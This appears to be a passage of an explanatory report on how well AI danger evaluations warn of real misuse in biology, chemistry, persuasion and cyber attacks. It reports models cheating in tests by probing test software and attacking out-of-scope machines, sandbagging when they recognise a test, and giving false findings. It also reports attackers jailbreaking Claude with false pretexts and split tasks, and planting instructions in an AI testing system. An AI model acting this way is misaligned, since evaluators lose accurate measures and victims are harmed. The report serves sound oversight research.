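Uplift trials address that question by randomly giving some people access to a model and comparing them with people who have only the internet. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is an influential early example. OpenAI hoped the method could become a "tripwire" signalling the need for caution and further testing.

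The study's 100 participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered five written questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards.

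Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on a 10-point accuracy scale than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Answers were also slightly more complete, but the model didn't save time or lead to more original methods. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift.

None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. The correction requires stronger evidence for each difference, because a study that makes many comparisons is likely to find some differences by luck. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5 per cent risk of a false positive in each, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent. If OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, the difference would have been significant.

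A stricter standard prevents false alarms, but it also makes a warning system more likely to miss a real danger. OpenAI recognised this and argued that missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. It could not say how large a gain would be dangerous, so there was no agreed threshold for a warning. The participants had found much of the hazardous information online without a model, which suggested to OpenAI that a lack of laboratory access and expertise limited attackers more than a lack of information did.

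### From written answers to the laboratory

Later models helped people much more with written work. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The success rate itself would rise by less than 4.7 times. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate with frontier models would be 54 per cent.

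Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts without models on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not using the models' full capability. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without models, so the result may not hold for novices in general.

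*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory, which found no such gain. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial and gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

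Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). In the group with models, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, though this difference just missed statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

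Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but weak evidence that they had no effect.

### Why the laboratory and the question sets disagree

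Hong and colleagues suggest that question sets overestimate the help a novice gets, because experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants also used the models unevenly, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

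Bad advice was another cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers at RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people with access to models as having requested the right materials for assembling DNA. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the laboratory bench. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded, so practical skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, in which case the others would have succeeded less often than 41 per cent of the time even with the right materials and method.

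Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and coped better with badly worded questions. They expect new trials could find a larger uplift. The 2025 trial is therefore a poor guide to current models, although better advice may not lead to better results in the laboratory.

Researchers also dispute how much a lack of laboratory experience hinders attackers. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people confuse two kinds of skill. Expert judgement, such as working out why an unfamiliar experiment has failed, takes years to acquire, but a beginner can learn basic techniques in weeks. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which supports this argument. But only 6.6 per cent of that group finished all three core tasks, even with free equipment and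 materials, so learning the individual techniques is not enough.

Automation could weaken the barrier further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the machines. People still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations do not show that a novice could do dangerous work there. If such laboratories become common, however, trials of novices working by hand will measure an obstacle that attackers may no longer face.

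### Can a trial forecast risk?

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). They asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows the median forecast of the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

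| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although the groups were too small to prove that forecasting skill mattered more than knowledge of the subject. The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after they learned the result. If a later trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with models and 5 per cent without, the estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent.

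This lets officials connect a trial result to a level of risk before the result comes in. But nobody can check the connection against events. A yearly risk of 0.3 per cent means one such outbreak in about 330 years, and 0.7 per cent means one in about 140, so decades without an outbreak would do little to show which estimate was right.

### Keeping up with new models

Laboratory trials are slow. Developers released four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running, and the results appeared in February 2026, almost six months after it ended. If open-weight models catch up in biology as fast as they do in hacking, such a late warning leaves little or no time to prepare.

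A researcher who worked on the Active Site trial, writing for METR, proposes running a similar trial about every six months and using question sets for the models released in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the estimated costs of two leading biology question sets, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Finding skilled staff was harder than finding money, as the trial took four people more than a year. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a danger after release, which is possible with a closed model but not with an open-weight one.

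In September 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Measuring how much a model helps experts requires a different kind of exercise. Anthropic gave expert teams 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5.2 to work on difficult research problems, one of which concerned viruses that infect bacteria. In results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, but no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The exercise had no comparison group, so the 15 days are the graders' opinion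 of how much the model helped rather than a measurement. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed Anthropic's next threshold, but complains that the company has not made clear what score would cross it.

### Chemistry

There is less public evidence on chemistry. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 expert-written questions developed with CAISSI, the US testing centre formerly called CAISI. The questions cover ordinary chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 models typically answered half the questions correctly and the best answered about 67 per cent.

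DualChem also measures whether models recognise a risk and act on it. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. The result therefore reflects weak safeguards as well as knowledge. Scale wanted to learn how much a novice could gain from a model, but question scores alone cannot measure this. Testers would also need to know how well novices do with a search engine, and whether they could put the answers into practice in a laboratory.

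### Influence operations

An influence operation is a covert campaign to change what people believe or how they act politically. Here researchers can test something close to the harmful act by letting a model try to persuade volunteers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest such experiments, in which researchers from AISI and universities had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The researchers compared people's opinions after a conversation with those of a control group.

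Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. Both had a larger effect than increasing the model's size or tailoring its arguments to the individual. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. An early-warning test of a model as released could understate the danger, because a campaign could train an open-weight model to persuade.

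Persuasion experiments measure how often a chatbot changes the minds of volunteers who have agreed to talk to it, but not how many people a real campaign could get to talk to it. Suppose a campaign reaches a million people, one in 1,000 of them talks to its chatbot, and the chatbot changes the minds of 4 per cent of those, or 40 people. A chatbot that is 50 per cent more persuasive would change 60 minds, but the original would change 400 if ten times as many people talked to it.

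Companies' reports of real campaigns give some evidence about reach. One example is OpenAI's October 2026 report, covered in The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who did not know its purpose, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

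The difference between the articles and the comments suggests that access to an audience mattered more than the ability to produce text. But such reports cannot show how the threat is changing over time, because a company sees only the campaigns that use its models and that it catches. A rise in reported cases could mean more campaigns or better detection. Anthropic's September report also included state-sponsored propaganda groups, but combining the two companies' cases would not show how many campaigns both missed.

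### What would count as defence?

Most published tests measure what models could add to an attack, or skills that attackers and defenders share. Separate measures of defence would have to track the steps that protect people.

One such step is the screening of DNA orders, in which suppliers check whether a customer is ordering genetic material from a dangerous organism. Testers could send suppliers harmless trial orders and record how many they stop, and also how many legitimate orders they delay. They would also need to know what share of suppliers screen at all, since even excellent screening by most suppliers does little if a customer can buy from one that doesn't screen. Gounder identifies gaps in DNA screening and in US rules on risky research, so better screening software alone would not fix them.

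For outbreak detection, a natural measure is the number of days between the first infections and the alarm. If cases double every five days, an alarm 15 days earlier lets the response start with an eighth as many cases. For vaccines, the equivalent is the time from identifying a disease to having enough safe doses. An AI system that designs a vaccine in a day saves little time if trials and manufacturing still take months.

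Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* names DNA screening and outbreak surveillance as ways society could reduce the risk. OpenAI's biodefence plan covers faster medical countermeasures, earlier warning of outbreaks and the measurement of "impact, risk, and resilience". These are intentions so far, and there appears to be no regular public series showing how much each generation of models improves screening, detection or vaccine development.

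Defence against influence operations has a similar gap. Platforms look for coordinated accounts, which pretend to be independent but work together. Company reports describe the networks that investigators caught, but the detection rate is unknown because the number of accounts a platform removes does not show how many it missed. Researchers could measure the rate by running a harmless network of test accounts with the platform's permission, then recording what share of them the platform finds, how long it takes and how many genuine users it wrongly flags.

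## Have evaluation results given warning of real attacks?

Tests showed that AI could find unknown software flaws, and this was many months before anyone documented attackers using AI that way. But attackers used AI to run most of a multi-step espionage campaign about seven months before any model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated intrusion.

| Capability | First seen in a test | First documented misuse | Gap |
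|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an unknown flaw with a purpose-built AI system | August 2024 (SQLite) | May 2026 (exploit reported by Google) | 21 months |
| Finding unknown flaws with publicly available models | June 2025 (CyberGym) | May 2026 (the same exploit) | 11 months |
| Carrying out a multi-step intrusion | April 2026 (The Last Ones) | September 2025 (espionage campaign) | −7 months |

Attackers may have misused AI in these ways earlier without anyone noticing or reporting it, so the warning time for flaw discovery may have been shorter than the table suggests.

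### Finding flaws

The SQLite flaw was an early sign, but a team in DARPA's competition built the system that found it, and few criminals could have done the same. The CyberGym result was a more practical warning because, according to Meserole, the Berkeley researchers found their 15 zero-days with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which anyone could pay to use.

Eleven months later, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case of an attacker having a zero-day exploit that the company believed AI had helped to develop. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a widely used open-source administration tool, according to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026). A criminal group had planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit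 first. Google did not identify the model. It did not believe the group had used its own Gemini, and it thought Claude Mythos unlikely, according to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*.

Other cases could change the date of first misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude in the spring of 2026 to write an exploit for an undocumented WordPress flaw, then broke into at least four websites with it. It also describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that had Claude search network appliance software for flaws around the clock. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic disrupted these operations between December 2025 and August 2026 but did not report them publicly until September.

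The gap also depends on what counts as finding a flaw. In the espionage campaign of September 2025, Claude found and exploited weaknesses in the victims' own systems. If those count, misuse followed the CyberGym result by only three months. The tests showed that misuse was possible, but a lead time of between three and 21 months is too uncertain for defenders to plan around.

### Multi-step intrusions

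Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including mapping networks, writing exploits, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

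The operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security companies and splitting the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its findings, which slowed them down.

At that time no model had come close to finishing The Last Ones. Even Claude Opus 4.6, released five months later, averaged 16 of the 32 steps with AISI's largest budget. If a government had decided to act only when a model completed the range, it would have acted seven months after the campaign.

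One reason is that AISI's models worked alone, while the spies could step in when judgement mattered. The spies also had many targets and needed only a few successes. If an attack had a 10 per cent chance of working on each of 30 independent targets, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9^30, or 96 per cent. A threshold for AI-run attacks therefore has to be set well below reliable, unaided success. Testers could set it at a certain number of completed steps, or measure how far a model gets with ten minutes of human help.

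An earlier incident gave better warning than the range did. In June 2025 Anthropic identified a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data and demand ransoms. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes him as having limited technical skills, yet he attacked 17 organisations in a month. He directed the work much more closely than the spies did, but the case showed that attackers were already using AI for whole operations.

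### The attacks of 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the spies' method spread to every class of attacker it investigated. In one case, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group used AI agents to collect more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 corporate customers of a software company in about 34 hours. The agents did nearly all the work, but people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material.

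None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Mythos-class models, although one of those models had been the first to complete The Last Ones. Restricted access and strong safeguards may have kept attackers from using them. Attackers did serious damage with weaker models, so a warning system based only on new records at the frontier can miss the models criminals are using.

A Russian espionage group exposed another weakness in the tests. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked the group's malware against security products and rewrote it until none of them flagged it. Irregular's tests that September found almost no improvement between two OpenAI models at avoiding detection. But even a model that is mediocre at evasion can succeed if it can check its work against the defender's products and keep retrying. A test that gives the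 model only one attempt, or no feedback, would underestimate this threat.

### PHP2Shell and the Binance theft

Two events in October 2026 are harder to count for or against early warning. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to write exploits before website owners could install the patches. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites.

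Five days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. The tests had correctly indicated that models could find serious flaws in important software, and this time defenders found them first. The emergency measures may have prevented mass attacks up to 26 October, or attackers may have been slower than people feared. Five days is also too short to rule out later attacks.

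In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, which included sham job interviews and hijacking one of the company's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

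If Segal is right, a test of how well models attack networks would have given no warning of the theft. The relevant test would measure how easily an outsider can take control of an AI tool that a company already trusts. A real incident had already given warning of this kind of takeover. Anthropic reported in September that a Russian-speaking criminal had planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then handed over the passwords and keys it held. The same attacker tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days.

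### Did forecasters see it coming?

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check than forecasts of attacks. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted scores about a year ahead. They first fitted a straight line between models' release dates and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve between those ratings and scores on a benchmark. On past data, the method's typical error for the best models was about 9.5 percentage points.

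They made separate forecasts for simple agent software and for the best software available. The choice of software made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, with their simple agent and 62 per cent with the best public one. The table gives their forecasts for the best software.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Leading models around that date | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
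|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 87% | about 80% | 93% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 66% | 82% (November 2025) | 100% |

The software forecast was 7 points too high, which is within the method's usual error. The hacking forecast was at least 16 points too low, although the 82 per cent comes from Irregular's chart, which includes results on subsets of the puzzles. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they did not account for gains from using more computing power on each task. They also noted that developers had put little effort into getting the best results on Cybench.

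### Were the 2026 models on trend?

In his June 2026 testimony, Meserole told Congress that the newest models' cyber capabilities followed a longstanding trend and were not a sudden jump. AISI had found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of its trends for hacking tasks. Both statements can be true because they are based on measurements of different skills.

Meserole's main numerical evidence was the software-engineering forecast, but the Cybench forecast in the same paper would have supported the opposite conclusion. He also cited flaws that models had found in real software since 2024. Because those discoveries were made with different budgets, they cannot show whether progress had sped up.

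Epoch AI's review found that Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in writing exploits, but that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Progress could therefore reasonably look steady to someone who looked mainly at flaw discovery, even though there was a jump in exploit writing.

The choice of scale also matters, because percentage scores flatten out near 100 and make a jump look small. A model that succeeds four times for every failure scores 80 per cent. A successor that doubles that ratio, to eight successes per failure, scores 89 per cent, and one that quadruples it scores 94 per cent.

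Meserole was right that policymakers should have expected models with serious cyber capabilities. But AISI's results suggest that even people who planned around the existing rate of progress would have had less time than they expected.

### Do test scores leave out the real risk?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that no capability test, however accurate, can measure risk by itself. Assessing risk requires identifying a danger and estimating how often it will occur and how much harm it will do. A benchmark identifies a danger and provides part of the frequency estimate, but it doesn't measure whether attackers will adopt the tool. Adoption depends on whether AI makes attacks cheaper, lets attackers reach more victims, requires little expertise and helps them avoid defences. The harm also depends on who the attackers are and whether AI allows new kinds of attack.

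Lukošiūtė and Swanda give image recognition as an example of misplaced effort. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny, calculated changes to a picture could make a computer misidentify it, and the first paper on the subject has more than 18,000 citations. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to a "striking absence" of documented cases in which criminals used the technique to harm a working system. People who want to fool a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

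*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a related criticism of testers who describe a success rate observed under test conditions as a probability. If a model completes 30 per cent of the attacks in a test, calling that a 30 per cent probability of a successful attack encourages people to apply the figure to networks and attackers that the test did not include.

The incidents since 2025 weaken the objection but do not remove it. Attackers did adopt AI for the reasons Lukošiūtė and Swanda had listed, such as lower costs and less need for expertise. But no one could have predicted from test scores alone which groups would adopt it first, or that they would mostly use models below the frontier.

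#### Linking scores to harm

Researchers use risk models to estimate the missing factors. Murray and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which each quantity's probability depends on those leading to it. Experts start from the hardest benchmark task that an AI model can complete and estimate the chance that an attacker completes each step of an attack, assuming that the previous step has succeeded. They also estimate the other factors in the team's formula for expected harm, such as the number of attackers. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total harm.

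A smaller network shows how a test result changes an estimate of risk. All the probabilities here are invented. Officials want to know the chance that criminals will use AI to carry out a major intrusion in a certain industry within six months. Three things have to be true:

1. The criminals can get a model that is capable of the attack. Officials think this is 30 per cent likely.
2. If such a model is available, the criminals use it. The chance is 25 per cent.
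3. If they use it, an attack succeeds. The chance is 40 per cent.

The risk is 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 3 per cent. Testers then run the available models on a cyber range, and one of them passes. A truly capable model would pass 90 per cent of the time, but a model that could not manage a real attack would still pass 20 per cent of the time, because the range has no human defenders. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that criminals can get a capable model:

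(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66.

| Situation | Capable model available | Criminals use it | Attack succeeds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% | 25% | 40% | 3% |
| A model passes | 66% | 25% | 40% | 7% |
| A model passes, and criminals are adopting AI quickly | 66% | 75% | 40% | 20% |
| A model passes, and companies improve their monitoring | 66% | 25% | 10% | 2% |

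Passing the test roughly doubles the estimated risk, rapid adoption then triples it, and better monitoring brings it below its starting level. This supports Lukošiūtė and Swanda's point that the score is only one of several things that matter. The score is still useful because it changes the estimate before any attack has happened. In a fuller network, reports of AI-run attacks would be evidence that a capable model is available, and would raise the first probability as well.

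#### Can events correct the models?

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that researchers can use breach reports and records of known flaws to correct cyber risk models, unlike biological ones. Jackson and colleagues propose testing a risk model directly by giving it only the information available before an incident, such as the GTG-1002 campaign, and seeing whether it predicts the incident.

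Murray and colleagues' results suggest that such checks are needed. Their model for espionage by the most capable states estimated that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the risk. The language models that simulated experts predicted that unreliable AI tools would slightly hinder even skilled spies, and the resulting small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large one. Part of the decrease was a statistical side effect, because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower than those in the estimate without AI and so left out some of the most damaging outcomes.

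The state-sponsored group GTG-1002 used AI for espionage at about that time, with some success. The case shows that unreliable AI can still be worth using, but it doesn't directly refute the model, because the group may not belong to the top tier of state attackers, and Claude's false claims did cause the kind of difficulty the simulated experts expected. In another scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, human experts estimated an increase in risk that was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

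The inputs go out of date as well. Murray and colleagues linked risk to scores on Cybench and BountyBench, and a model reaches their highest capability level when it can complete every task. Mythos Preview reached that level on Cybench in April 2026, so later models cannot raise any estimate that depends on it. Jackson and colleagues warn that networks need regular changes to their structure as well as their numbers. They also note that security companies' reports, a major source of data, may exaggerate threats that the companies sell protection against.

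### Why the record is thin

There is no reliable record of attacks against which to check these predictions. Many victims stay silent to protect their reputations. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15 per cent of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. Failed attacks are even less visible, as Murray and colleagues found when they looked for data on how often each step of an attack succeeds.

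Even when a victim investigates, it is hard to prove that the attacker used AI, because code written with AI can look like any other code and attackers can hide or fake the signs. Google, for example, could say only that it believed AI had helped to develop the zero-day exploit it found. Some malware does leave a clear trace because it contacts a language model while it runs. Speed can also be a sign, when an attack proceeds faster than a person could type.

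These losses compound. If victims reported 15 per cent of AI-aided attacks, investigators proved the use of AI in a third of those, and half of the proven cases became public, the public would learn of about 2.5 per cent. Only the 15 per cent figure comes from data, and it covers all cybercrime, but the example shows how a few published cases could represent a much larger number.

AI companies have the most detailed evidence, because they can read what attackers asked their models to do. For example, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But each company sees only its own users, and an attacker can divide the work between several companies' models. Criminals also steal customers' access keys, so their activity appears to come from a legitimate business. The companies decide what to publish, and Anthropic describes its September cases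 as the most notable it found rather than typical misuse.

No company can see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. As these models improve, more attackers may switch to them, and the number of cases that companies report could fall while attacks increase. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* suggests building honeypots, or decoy servers, designed to attract AI agents and reveal their methods. Decoy servers had already recorded the first confirmed attacks in the PHP2Shell case. They can record an attack whichever model the attacker uses, even if no victim reports it, but they detect only attacks on themselves.

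## What can make an evaluation misleading or harmful?

Few AI-aided attacks become public, so real events rarely reveal that a test was wrong, and testers have to look for errors in the tests themselves. Errors that make a model look weaker than it is lead defenders to prepare too late, while errors that make it look stronger waste effort and eventually reduce trust in the testers.

An evaluation's trend becomes misleading when the error in its scores changes from one model to the next. For example, if only the newest models' scores are too low, progress seems to slow down while it is continuing. A constant error does little harm to early warning, because the trend is still right even if every score is ten points too low.

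*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a model's success on a task proves it has at least the ability that task requires. This holds only if the model really did the work, and success on one kind of task is little evidence of ability on other kinds. A failure proves much less, since the same model might succeed under better conditions.

### Scores that are too low

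Poor elicitation can hide most of a model's ability. In the BountyBench tests of 2025, OpenAI's o3 repaired 90 per cent of flaws with OpenAI's agent software and 35 per cent with the testers' own. Evaluators can check for this by trying several kinds of agent software or by reading the transcripts, the full records of what a model did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faulty tools, either of which can lower a score for reasons unrelated to skill.

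Small token budgets also lower scores, and they hold back newer models more than older ones. Testers can check for this by plotting success against budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability. AISI is trying to find the budget beyond which extra tokens no longer help a model complete harder tasks. That budget will differ between fields, because extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

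A model may also perform differently because it recognises a test. Deliberately doing badly is called sandbagging. The clearest recent measurement comes from a test of safe behaviour that OpenAI published in November 2026, described in SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 92 per cent of the time when the testers said they were checking whether it respected warnings, but 18 per cent when they said the same test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material.

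This does not show that models hide their hacking skills, and there appears to be no published measurement of a frontier model doing so in a cyber test. But OpenAI also found that each new generation of its models recognises tests more often. If recognising a test also lowers a model's capability scores, those scores will understate its ability by more with each release, making progress look slower than it is.

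Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in an isolated test environment had worked out which organisation was running it, despite countermeasures. The institute earlier compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. Testers can also look for suspicious patterns, such as failing easy tasks but solving harder ones that require the same skills.

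### Scores that are too high

A public test can greatly overstate a model's ability if the model has memorised the flaws in it. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench but 39 per cent on flaws too recent for it to have memorised. That was still higher than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which the security company NeuralTrust puts at 11.5 per cent on unmemorised flaws.

Testers usually keep the tasks private or use flaws discovered after the model's training, so that the model can't have learned the answers in advance. Later models may have trained on those flaws, so testers need new ones for each generation. A change in the score may then reflect harder or easier flaws rather than a change in the models' ability.

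Cheating can also inflate a score. AISI defines cheating as any shortcut that breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope, whether or not the model means to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat in some cyber tests. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not part of the task and probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. If all 67 attempts had succeeded without anyone noticing, they could have raised GPT-5.4's success rate by up to 14 percentage points.

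AISI found these cheating attempts by having a second language model review each run, and that model probably missed some. Staff also read the transcripts before AISI publishes a capability result. AISI is not aware of any published score that was inflated by undetected cheating. Asking the models about their cheating is not a reliable check, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. This checking delays results. Cheating also seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

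A test without defenders probably overstates what a model could do to a well-guarded company, but the size of this error is unknown. One hint of its size is that GPT-6 Astra was far better at attacking networks than at avoiding detection in Irregular's September tests. Mistakes in building a test network can also make an attack too easy, as the router settings in AISI's Zero Energy range may have done.

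### Why a saturated test stops giving warning

Even an accurate test becomes useless for tracking progress once models score close to the maximum. This happened to AISI's hacking puzzles in the spring of 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved the longest tasks almost every time, even with a tight token limit.

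When a model succeeds at every task, a test may barely distinguish between very different levels of ability. Suppose a model has five attempts at each of six 12-hour tasks and succeeds all 30 times. A model with a true success rate of 95 per cent would do this about 21 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 99 per cent about 74 per cent of the time, so either rate is plausible. On the example curve used earlier to explain time horizons, 95 per cent success on 12-hour tasks means a 50 per cent horizon of about 220 hours, while 99 per cent means about 1,100 hours. If horizons double every 4.7 months, that difference is about 11 months of progress.

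A chart of percentage scores also flattens near 100, however fast the models improve, and an official could mistake this for a real slowdown.

Tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months", according to Stanford's AI Index, quoted in The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026). David Slater, co-founder of the security testing company Armadin, said his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

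Zero Energy, a range that took AISI five months to build, had an even shorter useful life. Judging by model release dates, it went from unsolved to saturated in about two months, between GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI unveiled on 3 September (Mathrubhumi, 2026).

### Making the record last longer

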